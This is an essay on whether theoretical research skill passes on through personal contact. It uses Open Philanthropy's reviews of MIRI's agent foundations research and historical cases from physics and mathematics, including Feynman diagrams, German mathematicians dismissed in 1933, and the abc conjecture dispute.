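In 2016, while deciding how much money to give MIRI, Open Philanthropy made an unusually thorough attempt to find out what outsiders thought of MIRI's research. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four were about uncertainty over unproved mathematical statements, and the fifth was about how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI favoured work by newer staff, to help show whether another recruit would be worth funding.

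Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, who ran its grants on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research would make AI safer. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed the fifth result, logical induction, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential.

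The reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. They made an exception for a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written, and they were divided about another paper. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and, much more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. It gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. If it had wanted MIRI to grow as fast as possible, it would have recommended $1.5 million a year for two years.

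The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and thought a supervised student would have done substantially better. So although they doubted the value of MIRI's research, they assumed that working under an experienced researcher matters a great deal.

Before the review, MIRI predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. If that is true, the reviews provide no evidence of whether it had. For example, if reviewers dislike 80% of important papers and 80% of unimportant ones, a bad review doesn't change the odds that a paper is important. But the reviewers did not treat all the papers alike, so their opinions must have depended to some extent on what was in them.

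MIRI (2016) replied that the two papers the reviewers had dismissed as unimportant led directly to logical induction. If the reviewers couldn't foresee this, it said, either MIRI had explained itself badly or the importance of the results was "inherently difficult to assess from the papers alone". A better writer could fix bad explanations, but the second possibility would mean that readers lacked tacit knowledge. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) quotes a similar view that Yudkowsky expressed in 2016. He expected the ideas that end up in a safe AI to be so simple that a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for five years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that."

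Among the advisers, Christiano had thought about these topics for the longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem more deeply than the others. But he had also had the most time to absorb MIRI's opinions, and may have written papers with its staff, which would explain his optimism equally well.

### Dewey's assessment and a larger grant

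In 2017 Dewey published his own view of the part of MIRI's agenda called highly reliable agent design, which covers most of agent foundations. He agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying in most or all of the ways MIRI said they were. This is some evidence against the sceptic, because it shows that an outsider could see the problems MIRI saw after many conversations with its staff.

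He often came away from those conversations without a crisp reason to believe that solving the problems was necessary for making AI safe. He and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write detailed versions of the case, but the results did not capture MIRI's views very well or persuade him. He fell back on a simple version, which was that people who don't understand how an AI system should reason will make mistakes in designing it, and even small mistakes could be catastrophic. MIRI's staff may have had reasons they could not articulate, or they may have been more confident than their reasons justified.

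Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research, and about 10% once he allowed for the alternatives. One of his objections, as Rice and Manheim report, was that nobody seemed to have found a use for AIXI in real systems, even though it is a mathematical description of an ideal agent and very close in spirit to MIRI's work.

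Dewey also asked why so few AI researchers supported the agent foundations agenda. MIRI is outside academia and writes unlike academics, but poor communication alone does not explain the lack of support. Dewey thought the 2016 reviewers had mostly described the papers' questions and aims accurately, which he would not have expected if they had misunderstood them. Researchers had also taken up other topics that MIRI proposed in the same style, such as how to specify human values and how to build AI systems that accept correction.

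Dewey himself supplied the best counterexample. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant step forward in philosophy, mainly because of conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had studied it seriously. Few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he attributed to social dynamics and poor communication. So good work can fail to win supporters, but he knew of no comparable group of outsiders who had studied the rest of the agenda closely and been impressed by it.

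Open Philanthropy found one such person that year and gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half its budget. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), a major reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was so enthusiastic. It was also less worried than before that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical of the research, and the review made it more confident only that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

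The researcher's review shows that someone outside MIRI could see merit in one of its results. But it is a single opinion, and if enough able people look at a piece of work, one of them will probably love it.

Five years later, researchers still disagreed about what the agenda was for. Rice and Manheim collected four arguments for it from papers, online discussions and consultation with experts:

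- **Incidental utility.** The research teaches us something useful for AI safety, whether or not it is the best thing to work on.
- **Deconfusion.** There is little hope of aligning advanced AI while people are so confused about minds and agency.
- **Precise specification.** The research will produce a theory exact enough to build at least one AI system whose reasoning its makers understand.
- **Prediction.** The research will produce a theory exact enough to foresee roughly what any AI system will do, including systems built by other methods.

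The precise specification argument is that we can understand at least one system, while the prediction argument is that we can understand every system. Rice and Manheim found critics who seemed to attribute the prediction argument to MIRI, but no MIRI researcher who had made it. One critic, Rohin Shah, thought MIRI's theories would always be too imprecise for anyone to build several further layers of theory on them. One would expect this disagreement in a field without a paradigm, where people dispute what would count as success as well as who has achieved it.

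### The theoreticians' regress

Open Philanthropy had trouble finding people who were clearly qualified to judge MIRI's work. A qualified reviewer must, among other things, be able to tell which results are important, but outsiders can't check whether a reviewer can do this unless they already know which results are important.

Physicists have faced a similar circular problem. After his work on lasers, Collins studied a dispute over gravitational waves, ripples in spacetime predicted by Einstein's theory of gravity. In 1969 Joseph Weber announced that he was detecting them, but others could not confirm it. A good detector is one that gives the correct result, but nobody could know the correct result without a good detector. Collins called this the experimenters' regress. The laser builders had avoided it because anyone could see whether a laser worked.

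Daniel Kennefick, a historian of physics, argued in *Controversies in the History of the Radiation Reaction problem in General Relativity* (1997) that theorists can have the same problem. In 1918 Einstein published the quadrupole formula, which gives the rate at which accelerating masses lose energy by emitting gravitational waves. His derivation used an approximation that holds only for very weak gravity, so it did not cover two stars orbiting each other under their own gravity. Whether such stars lose energy and spiral together remained open for decades.

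Theorists could not solve the full equations for two stars, so they approximated, often by expanding the equations in powers of *v*/*c*, the speed of the stars divided by the speed of light. The largest corrections to Newton's theory are of order (*v*/*c*)², but the loss of energy appears only at order (*v*/*c*)⁵. For stars moving at a thousandth of the speed of light, the corrections are about one part in a million and the loss is about one part in a quadrillion. To find the loss, a theorist had to complete a long, many-stage calculation without making a mistake.

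Theorists got different answers. Some recovered Einstein's formula. Leopold Infeld, a former assistant of Einstein's, and his colleague Scheidegger concluded that the stars lose no energy. Smith and Havas found in 1965 that the stars gain energy. Nobody could settle the matter by using the correct method because, as Kennefick put it, "the right scheme would be the one which gave the right result", and theorists needed the right scheme to know the right result. They had to judge a calculation by the skill of the person who did it, but they judged that skill by the same calculation.

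At a conference in 1973, Havas argued that the question was still open. The published proceedings contain six replies, two sympathetic, two opposed and two neutral. Seven years later, Walker and Will reviewed the well-known calculations and argued that those carried through enough steps had given the formula, while those that stopped early had not. They also found a couple that stopped early and got the formula anyway, because their errors cancelled out.

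In 1974 the astronomers Joseph Taylor and Russell Hulse discovered a pulsar that orbits another star. In 1978 Taylor announced that the orbit was shrinking as the quadrupole formula predicts. Someone in the audience asked which prediction he meant, but Taylor didn't know that theorists disagreed about it. Kennefick (2014) argues in *Relativistic Lighthouses* that the pulsar revived the theorists' dispute by making it matter, then helped to end it in the mid-1980s. The measurements could not show which derivations were sound, but they counted against any method that gave a different result.

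The case does not show that the theorists lacked skill. Kip Thorne and his student William Burke had derived the formula by a new method in 1970, years before anyone could test it. But Infeld and Havas were also experienced relativists, and before the pulsar an outsider could not have told whose judgement to trust. A sceptic about agent foundations need only claim that outsiders are in the same position with that field, where researchers have had nothing like the pulsar to test their ideas against. They also lack an agreed starting point like Einstein's equations, which the relativists all accepted even though they disagreed about what followed from them.

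A theorist can sometimes break the circle by finding the mistake. In the 1990s, Wilson, Mathews and Marronetti reported simulations in which two neutron stars crush each other into black holes before they merge. *The central density of neutron stars in close binaries* showed that part of their explanation was false, because the extra gravity they blamed does not arise at the level of approximation they had claimed. In *Possible explanation for star-crushing effect in binary neutron star simulations*, Flanagan then traced the effect to a wrong definition of momentum density in one of their equations, which he could do without first deciding whether they were competent.

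Even so, the dispute did not quite end. *Are neutron stars crushed?* reports that Wilson and Mathews corrected the equation and still found compression, though about ten times less. They went on using the effect to explain gamma-ray bursts and a new class of supernova.

### What outsiders can check

Logical induction is the best reply to the sceptic. Its proofs involve no approximations, so readers can check them whatever they think of the authors. A group with only shared opinions would be unlikely to produce it. It also counts in favour of MIRI's research taste. The 2016 reviewers thought the two earlier papers belonged to lines of research that were unlikely to be productive, but those papers had already led to a result that a distinguished outsider admired. However, MIRI knew about that result when it answered the reviewers, so its confidence in the papers was partly hindsight.

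The reply works for the mathematics but not for its relevance to AI safety. Dewey had reviewed logical induction before he published his estimate of 10%, so he could accept the result and still doubt that it would help. A published proof also can't show whether its authors had a rare talent or a skill they could have taught.

The reports from Soares's team are more direct evidence about teaching. If Barnett really learned to predict Soares's objections, talent is not the full explanation, though a sceptic would also expect a pupil to pick up his mentor's opinions.

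The flaw Barnett found in Gillen's model is better evidence of skill, because anyone can confirm it, whatever they think of Soares. If researchers who had worked with a mentor found such flaws sooner than equally able people who had only read the papers, that would count against both the sceptic and the view that only talent matters. It would not show that the models were worth studying, and the field still has no agreed standard for judging that.

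## Does theoretical skill spread by personal contact?

Agent foundations has too few researchers for a fair comparison between those who learned from a mentor and those who learned by reading. Physics and mathematics are larger and older, and historians and economists have studied who learned what from whom in those fields without relying on experts' descriptions of their own thinking.

### Feynman diagrams

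The historian David Kaiser argues in *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* that theoretical physics takes labour and skill. He complains that scholars treated it as pure thought for too long, taking seriously the physicist George Gamow's joke that he could lie on a couch with his eyes closed and nobody could tell whether he was working. Kaiser's counterexample is a method of calculation that Richard Feynman introduced in 1948.

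Feynman invented his diagrams for quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how electrons and light interact. Physicists can't solve its equations exactly, so they approximate the answer by adding up a series of terms. When two electrons repel each other, the largest term comes from the exchange of one photon, a particle of light. Terms with a second photon are roughly 137 times smaller, but there are more of them, and it was easy to lose one or count it twice in pages of algebra.

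Feynman drew a diagram for each term, with straight lines for electrons and wavy lines for photons, and had rules for turning every line and junction into part of an integral. If we ignore diagrams that differ only by swapping the two outgoing electrons, there is one diagram with a single photon and nine at the next level:

- two in which the electrons exchange two photons, whose lines either cross or don't
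- two in which one of the electrons emits an extra photon before the exchange and reabsorbs it afterwards
- four in which an electron emits and reabsorbs the extra photon entirely before or entirely after the exchange
- one in which the exchanged photon briefly becomes an electron and its antiparticle.

Feynman presented his diagrams to a small meeting of leading physicists in Pennsylvania in the spring of 1948, and most of them came away confused. Freeman Dyson, a young British physicist, spent much longer with him that year. In 1949 Dyson published explicit rules for using the diagrams and showed how each one corresponds to a term in the perturbation series. He also coached a group of postdoctoral researchers at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, who then took jobs elsewhere and taught the method to their own students.

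Kaiser traced the spread of Feynman diagrams from 1948 to 1954 through the personal contacts of the people who used them. He found that physicists who became proficient had nearly always worked with someone who already was, even though Dyson's papers were available to anyone whose library took the *Physical Review*. Dyson's group at Princeton was at the centre of this network of contacts.

Personal contact was harder to get in Japan and the Soviet Union. In Japan, Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and his students had developed their own version of quantum electrodynamics during the war, and two members of his circle, Ziro Koba and Gyo Takeda, drew their own diagrams for similar calculations. Japanese theorists took up Feynman's method quickly with much less help from its inventors, though they had some because Tomonaga spent a year at Princeton from 1949. Soviet physicists could read the journals, but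 the Cold War had cut off most visits and letters, and they adopted the diagrams more slowly.

But by 1954 the Soviet physicists Lev Landau, Alexei Abrikosov and Isaak Khalatnikov were using the new methods for original work on how an electron's effective charge changes at very short distances, though none of them had trained with Feynman or Dyson. So the texts could be enough for outstanding theorists who had a few years to learn, or for a group that already had most of the skill. The Japanese case fits Thurston's experience of explaining a proof in two minutes to people who shared his background.

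The slow start in the Soviet Union may have had other causes. Several of its best theorists were busy with nuclear weapons. A physicist who publishes no diagrams may also be able to use them but see no reason to. Julian Schwinger, who had a rival method at Harvard, certainly understood Feynman's and still avoided it. People at Princeton had colleagues who wanted the calculations done and would read the results. Kaiser's evidence is therefore stronger on how the habit of using diagrams spread than on how the ability did, though the two are hard to separate when a technique is new.

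Even good teaching did not make the method reliable. Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll, who learned it at the Institute, used it to calculate a small correction to the electron's magnetism. They published a coefficient of −2.973 in 1950. Seven years later André Petermann and Charles Sommerfield found that the correct value was about −0.328.

Students now learn the diagrams from textbooks with worked examples and exercises, and computer programs can generate and evaluate many of them automatically. Much of what Dyson's postdocs learned in person was therefore relational tacit knowledge, which people could write down and eventually did. The diagrams needed personal contact most when they were new, before anyone knew which steps would confuse a beginner. That is some reason to expect that a young field such as agent foundations also needs personal contact. One large difference is that Dyson's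 postdocs, unlike newcomers to agent foundations, could check whether they had learned the method by repeating a calculation with a known answer.

### Students who lost their professors

A historian can't rule out that Dyson attracted better postdocs to begin with. The economist Fabian Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, studied a case in which students lost good teachers for reasons unrelated to the students' ability. In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which employed most German professors. In 1933 and 1934, the universities dismissed 41 of their 224 mathematics professors, including John von Neumann and Richard Courant. That 18% had produced 47% of the group's output, measured by papers in top journals weighted by later citations.

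The losses were uneven. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematicians and Berlin five of 13, while Munich lost none of its nine. Waldinger scored each department by the average citation-weighted output of its professors before the dismissals. If three professors score 1, 2 and 3, the department scores 2. Losing the best lowers the score to 1.5, and losing the weakest raises it to 2.5. Some departments lost a below-average professor, so their measured quality went up.

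He then looked at all 690 people who received a doctorate in mathematics from a German university between 1923 and 1938. He compared the change in results at departments with dismissals to the change over the same years at departments without dismissals. This removes any constant advantage that Göttingen had over Munich, as well as anything that affected the whole country. It relies on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends.

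| Outcome for doctoral students | Average for all students | Effect of one standard deviation more faculty quality |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Later became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Received at least one citation in their career | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of citations in their career | 11.2 | +6.3 |

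Each of these effects is very large, at a little over half the average for all students. Talent is an unlikely explanation, because the dismissals changed the teachers but left the students mostly the same. Even those who graduated in 1938 had, on average, entered university in 1930, before the dismissals. Waldinger also reports that excluding Jewish students, who faced persecution themselves, made no difference to the results. Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) adds that the students whose careers suffered most were those whose supervisors had been highly cited, so losing a particular person mattered as well as the turmoil in the department.

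However, the study compares having very good mathematicians nearby with having fairly good ones, not teachers with texts. Every student in it had a library and a department full of mathematicians. Students in the weakened departments could still read everything Courant had published, but the printed work did not make up for his absence.

A supervisor could have helped his students in several ways without passing on tacit skill. A leading mathematician can give a student an important, solvable problem, and the student may write a fine dissertation without learning how to find such a problem. He can also correct the draft, recommend it to an editor, and write the letter that gets the student a job. That first job might explain much of the student's later career. About half of these students also qualified as schoolteachers, and someone who teaches in a school for forty years has little time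 to write papers that others will cite. Losing a supervisor halfway through a dissertation also delayed a student's work.

The career-long citations suggest a lasting effect, but it could come from either a learned skill or a good start to a career. Separating them would require following students who got equally good jobs and checking whether those with better supervisors later chose better problems without help.

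### Professors who lost their colleagues

If mathematicians pick up tacit skill simply by being near people who have it, established researchers should benefit from good colleagues too. Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, used the same dismissals to look for this benefit among physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts. He found none within departments, even from very good colleagues.

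The working-paper version, *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009), follows researchers at all 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938 and uses the dismissals to predict how the number and quality of each person's colleagues changed. The number of papers published by researchers who stayed in the damaged departments changed little relative to researchers in departments that had lost nobody. The result was the same for researchers under and over 50, and for theoretical physicists alone, who had no laboratories to take over from the people who left.

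For mathematicians, the estimates rule out a gain of more than 0.035 papers a year for each extra point in their colleagues' average score. The typical mathematician published 0.33 papers a year in the leading journals, so this is a tight limit for one point. But the average could fall by more than one point in a department that lost several stars, so the study does not rule out a moderate effect in places like Göttingen. It also counts papers and citations, and a colleague's influence on someone's choice of problems might not affect either within five years.

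By contrast, losing a co-author of average quality made physicists about 13% less productive and chemists about 16.5% less. Only the loss of a recent co-author had this effect. The drop also appeared in papers they wrote without the lost co-author, so it wasn't only due to joint projects ending. Azoulay, Zivin and Wang, whom Waldinger cites, found a similar fall of 5 to 10% among life scientists whose co-authors had died. Mathematicians in the 1930s rarely wrote papers together, and only one of those who stayed had lost a co-author, so these data don't show whether such a loss affected them too.

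Doctoral students, then, depended heavily on the quality of the professors around them, while professors hardly depended on the quality of their colleagues. We would expect this if people acquire research skill in a few years of apprenticeship and then keep it. A trained mathematician still knows how to choose a problem after a colleague emigrates. The finding counts against the idea that everyone in a good department continually absorbs research skill from the people around them. For people trying to grow a field, it would mean that time with experts helps researchers most at the start of their careers.

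A summary of *Peer Effects in Science* that covers both findings attributes the contrast between students and professors to networks. Professors already know people at other universities, whereas students depend on whoever is in the building. But people get jobs, news and introductions through networks as well as skill, so the contrast would look much the same if supervisors had given their students contacts and taught them no skills.

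### Rewriting the classification of finite simple groups

Mathematicians have occasionally worried that a proof would become useless once the people who understood it had died. The best-known case is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is an abstract description of symmetry. For example, a group can describe the ways of turning a cube that leave it looking the same. A finite group is simple if it can't be broken down into smaller groups, much as a prime number can't be factored. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which consist of several infinite families and 26 exceptions.

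About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof, mostly between the 1950s and the 1980s. It runs to more than 10,000 pages across several hundred journal articles. Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in the early 1980s that it was complete. The experts knew how the articles fitted together, which ones contained errors, and how to repair them, but a newcomer had no single place to look this up.

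The proof had a gap because it relied on a long manuscript about quasithin groups that Geoffrey Mason had neither finished nor published. Some specialists knew of the problem, but most mathematicians kept citing the theorem as proved. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with two volumes totaling more than 1,200 pages. Until then, someone who knew the right people was better informed than a reader who trusted the announcement, as Thurston had found at Berkeley.

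Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began writing a new, unified version of the proof in the 1980s. The first volume appeared in 1994, two years after Gorenstein's death, and Lyons and Solomon continued with other colleagues as their generation grew old. Few students had entered the subject because its main problem was considered solved, so hardly anyone could learn what they knew by working beside them. In 2011 Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon published a much shorter book that outlines the original argument and explains where to find each part.

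These people knew the literature better than anyone, and they spent decades of their careers acting on the belief that a stranger could not learn the proof from it. That is stronger evidence than a remark in an interview. They also believed that the knowledge could be written down. They expected a better text to make up for the missing apprentices, so most of the knowledge they were afraid of losing was relational. We will know whether they were right only when people who never met them try to use the books.

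The new volumes preserve the ability to follow and repair the proof, but they were not meant to teach anyone to find a theorem of that size. Gorenstein seems to have had the skill of running such a project, and it may have been lost when he died.

### The abc dispute

The group theorists agreed on what was missing, but the two sides in the dispute over Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture did not. Mochizuki, who works at Kyoto University, posted it in August 2012 in four papers totaling about 500 pages.

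The conjecture is about sums *a* + *b* = *c* of whole numbers with no common factor. The radical of such a sum is the product of the distinct primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. For 5 + 27 = 32, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so the radical is 30, which is unusually small because the radical is normally well above *c*. The conjecture states that for any ε > 0, only finitely many such sums have *c* greater than the radical raised to the power 1 + ε. Since 32 is about 30 to the power 1.02, 5 + 27 = 32 is one of them for ε = 0.01 but not for ε = 0.1.

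His theory, called inter-universal Teichmüller theory, uses a large new vocabulary and builds on many years of his earlier papers. Its supporters include Yuichiro Hoshi, who works with him in Kyoto, and Go Yamashita and Mohamed Saïdi, who went through it with him in long series of private seminars and discussions. Ivan Fesenko, then at Nottingham, estimated in 2015 that an expert in a neighbouring field would need about 500 hours to understand it. Most number theorists who tried to read the papers alone gave up, and workshops in Oxford and Kyoto did little to change that.

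So far, this is what the tacit-skill explanation predicts, because the readers failed and several of the people who spent months with the author succeeded. In March 2018, Peter Scholze of Bonn and Jakob Stix of Frankfurt spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and Hoshi. Scholze won a Fields Medal that summer, and Stix is a specialist in the area from which Mochizuki's theory grew. Both left convinced that the proof fails at one step, Corollary 3.12 of the third paper.

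Roughly, Mochizuki measures the same kind of quantity in several separate copies of the real numbers and compares the results. To get an inequality about ordinary numbers, he has to match up the copies. Scholze and Stix argued that if he does this consistently, scale factors appear that the proof ignores, and if he allows enough vagueness to absorb these factors, the inequality becomes empty. Similarly, someone who compares a stick measured in inches with one measured in centimetres has to convert the units. If she instead allows every reading to be wrong by a factor of 2.54, she can no longer tell which of two sticks of similar length is longer.

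Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had treated things as identical that his theory must keep distinct, and that their simplified version was not his argument. Hoshi agreed with him. In 2021 a journal edited at Mochizuki's institute published the papers. Mochizuki had recused himself from the decision. Scholze repeated the objection in a review. Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona has since offered his own reconstruction of the proof, which neither Mochizuki nor Scholze accepts.

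A week may have been too short for Scholze and Stix to acquire something that Yamashita and Saïdi had acquired over months. But a supporter could say this of any critic who still disagreed, however long the critic had stayed. It is equally possible that months of friendly explanation persuaded people of a mistake, or that doubters went home early and only the sympathetic remained. Personal contact passed on a conviction that the proof works, but an outsider cannot tell from this whether it also passed on understanding. An outsider has the same difficulty in interpreting Barnett's ability to predict Soares's objections.

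A formal proof could end the dispute. In 2025 Mochizuki supported formalizing his theory in Lean, a proof assistant, but no such proof had appeared by the end of that year, and neither side had changed its position since 2018. If someone completed one, critics would have to accept it, because the abc conjecture itself is short enough for anyone to check that the computer has proved the right statement. A failed attempt would settle less, since supporters could say that the people who did the formalizing had misunderstood the theory. Scholze had already had one of his own theorems checked in Lean. He was not completely sure of a proof he had written with Dustin Clausen, so in December 2020 he asked for volunteers to formalize it, and they finished in July 2022.

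Conceptual alignment research has no equivalent of the abc conjecture, a short statement that everyone wants proved, so formal proofs would settle less there.

### Theory compared with the laboratory

For both Collins's laser builders and these theorists, the published account was correct but not enough for most readers, and people usually learned the skill from someone who already had it. The kinds of tacit knowledge involved are less alike.

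| Kind of tacit knowledge | In the laboratory | In theory |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | How close the capacitor must be to the electrode | Which published proofs have gaps, and how to use a new diagram without losing a term |
| Somatic | Shaping and adjusting parts by hand and eye | Almost none, unless a feeling that a formula looks wrong counts |
| Collective | Which sources of error a careful experimenter must rule out | Which problems are worth years of work, and when a sketched argument counts as a proof |

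Most of the tacit knowledge these studies document, in both theory and experiment, is relational. Dyson and the group theorists tried to reduce it, and the later laser article included scale drawings for the same purpose. Theorists may have the easier job. An experimenter often can't tell which features of her apparatus matter, as the laser builders could not, whereas a theorist could in principle state everything her proof depends on.

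Laboratory work has a special reputation for craft because it draws on somatic knowledge, or bodily skill. But such knowledge played a small part even in the laser study, since anyone told that the lead had to be short could have shortened it. Theoretical work can therefore involve almost no somatic knowledge and still be hard to learn from written sources.

Theory may be worse off than experiment when it comes to collective knowledge. Physicists who disagreed about how to build a laser could switch one on, which tested their shared judgement against something outside the group. Theorists can test theirs against calculations with known answers, as Dyson's postdocs did, or through proofs that strangers can check, as most mathematicians do. Mochizuki's circle had neither in a form its critics accepted, so its members could teach newcomers their standards without anyone finding out whether those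 standards were good.

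## Can conceptual research be taught by exercises and written methods?

If much of what theorists learn from each other could be written down but hasn't been, written methods and good exercises should be able to replace part of an apprenticeship. Mathematics teachers have tried this since at least 1945, when George Pólya published *How to Solve It*, and education researchers have measured how well it works.

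### Strategies that are too broad to use

A heuristic is a strategy that often helps with a problem but doesn't guarantee a solution. Pólya's book has a short dictionary of them, which includes working backwards, using an analogy and looking at special cases. Special cases help with a sum like this:

1/(1 × 2) + 1/(2 × 3) + 1/(3 × 4) + … + 1/(*n* × (*n* + 1))

A student who can't see a formula can work out the first few cases. One term gives 1/2, two give 2/3, three give 3/4 and four give 4/5, so she might guess that *n* terms give *n*/(*n* + 1). She can then prove this by induction, which means checking the first case and showing that each case implies the next. If the first *k* terms add up to *k*/(*k* + 1), adding one more gives

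*k*/(*k* + 1) + 1/((*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)) = (*k*² + 2*k* + 1)/((*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)) = (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2)

which is what the formula predicts for *k* + 1 terms.

Mathematicians recognised their own habits in Pólya's descriptions, but teachers had trouble getting students to use them. Alan Schoenfeld reviewed the research in *Learning to think mathematically* (1992). Through the 1970s there was little evidence that teaching heuristics worked, and two studies found that students didn't apply the strategies to new areas. Schoenfeld's explanation was that Pólya had described each strategy well enough for a reader to recognise it, but not well enough for a newcomer to use it.

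Looking at special cases is a good example. Suppose a student has to find how the roots of a polynomial are related to the roots of the polynomial with its coefficients reversed. Trying *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, as in the sum, can waste a lot of time here. The useful special cases are polynomials that factor easily. For instance, 2*x*² + 9*x* + 4 is (2*x* + 1)(*x* + 4), with roots −1/2 and −4. Its reverse, 4*x*² + 9*x* + 2, is (*x* + 2)(4*x* + 1), with roots −2 and −1/4. Each root of one is the reciprocal of a root of the other, so the student now knows what to prove.

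Schoenfeld (2013), in *Reflections on Problem Solving Theory and Practice*, wrote that each strategy Pólya named is a family of strategies. There are at least a dozen ways to "solve an easier related problem", for example. He thought students could learn the strategies in a family one at a time once someone had listed them. If so, much of what Pólya's readers lacked was relational tacit knowledge, which a more detailed text could supply.

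### A test with booklets and tapes

Schoenfeld (1979), in *Explicit Heuristic Training as a Variable in Problem-Solving Performance*, had already tested part of this idea on seven volunteers, all science and mathematics students at Berkeley. He randomly chose four to train in five strategies. Everyone worked on the same 20 practice problems over two weeks and saw the same solutions. He taught almost entirely through booklets and tape recordings so that his own enthusiasm couldn't favour one group.

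The four trained students had a list of the strategies in front of them, and notes beside each solution showed where a strategy was used. They practised one strategy per session. The other three got the problems in a scrambled order and no list, to see whether they would work out the strategies on their own.

| | Trained (4 students) | Untrained (3 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Test problems solved before | 4 of 20 | 5 of 15 |
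| Test problems solved after | 13 of 20 | 5 of 15 |
| Change for each student | +3, +2, +2, +2 | +1, 0, −1 |

If the training had made no difference, the four trained students would have had a 1 in 35 chance of showing the four largest gains. But two of them had solved nothing on the first test, so they had more room to improve, and they finished with the same scores as two of the untrained students.

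One problem on the second test asked how many subsets a set of *n* elements has. Trying *n* = 1, 2 and 3 gives 2, 4 and 8, which suggests 2 to the power *n*. All four trained students solved it. None of the untrained students tried small values of *n*, although they had seen four similar solutions and could later quote some of the practice problems almost word for word. This is evidence against the idea that people will pick up a strategy just by reading enough good solutions. However, one untrained student did work out a different strategy, reducing the number of variables, so people can sometimes learn a strategy without being taught it.

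Two of the five strategies produced no clear benefit. One was setting subgoals, which Schoenfeld concluded was a label for several different skills. He had also chosen test problems that resembled the practice problems, so the experiment shows that students can learn a strategy from a text and use it on similar problems. A later German study of 28 student teachers also found that problem-solving practice plus training in heuristics worked significantly better than practice alone.

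### Noticing that an approach isn't working

During the second test, Schoenfeld reminded all the students every five minutes to stop and look over their work, and told the trained ones to look at the list as well. One trained student needed the reminder on this problem:

(*p*² + 1)(*q*² + 1)(*r*² + 1)(*s*² + 1)/(*pqrs*) ≥ 16, for positive *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*

The easy way is to prove that (*p*² + 1)/*p* is at least 2, and then multiply four such factors together. She knew the strategy and had the list in front of her, but she began a long algebraic calculation and looked at the list only at the first reminder. Schoenfeld concluded that students have to learn when to use a strategy as well as how.

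He later recorded more than a hundred attempts by high school and college students to solve unfamiliar problems. In about 60% of them, the students quickly chose an approach and stuck to it whether or not it was working. One pair did this for the full 20 minutes and then couldn't say how their result would have helped. A mathematician working on a difficult problem spent more than half his time making sense of it. He could readily recall fewer of the relevant facts than most of the students who tried it, but he kept checking his progress, dropped the approaches that weren't working, and solved the problem.

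While students in Schoenfeld's problem-solving course worked in small groups, he walked around and asked them what exactly they were doing, why they were doing it, and how it helped them. At first they couldn't answer, and it took most of a semester for them to get into the habit of discussing the answers before he asked. After the course, fewer than 20% of attempts followed the pattern common before it, and Schoenfeld reports that students solved more problems. Because this compares attempts before and after the course, some of the improvement may have come from a semester of practice and learning new mathematics.

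Anyone can read the three questions in a few seconds, but the students still needed months with a teacher who kept asking them. That is a reason to value personal contact even for a skill that somebody has fully written down. The teacher needs to judge whether a student's unexpected approach might work, but doesn't need any secret knowledge. Soares's team sometimes spent months on work he considered unpromising, and might have gained from someone asking the same questions every week. But in agent foundations the third question is much harder to answer, because researchers disagree about what would help.

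### Learning the background mathematics

In 2018 Garrabrant published about 30 exercises for people who wanted to prepare for agent foundations research. The collection, *Fixed Points*, covers theorems about functions that have a fixed point, meaning a point *x* where *f*(*x*) = *x*. In one exercise, the reader proves that any continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point.

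To solve it, let *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) − *x*. Then *g*(0) ≥ 0 because *f*(0) ≥ 0, and *g*(1) ≤ 0 because *f*(1) ≤ 1. A continuous function can't change sign without passing through zero, so *g*(*x*) = 0 somewhere, and *f*(*x*) = *x* there. The next step in the exercise is to explain why this fails if the interval leaves out its endpoints. The function *x*/2 is a counterexample because its only fixed point is 0, which is no longer in the interval.

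Logical induction uses the same theorem in more dimensions. In the simplest case, the market has one share, which will pay either $1 or nothing, and the traders' demand for it changes continuously with its price. Let *f* raise the price when the traders want to buy and lower it when they want to sell, keeping it between $0 and $1. By the exercise, *f* leaves some price unchanged. At that price, the traders either want no shares, are buying at $1, or are selling at $0, so they can't profit.

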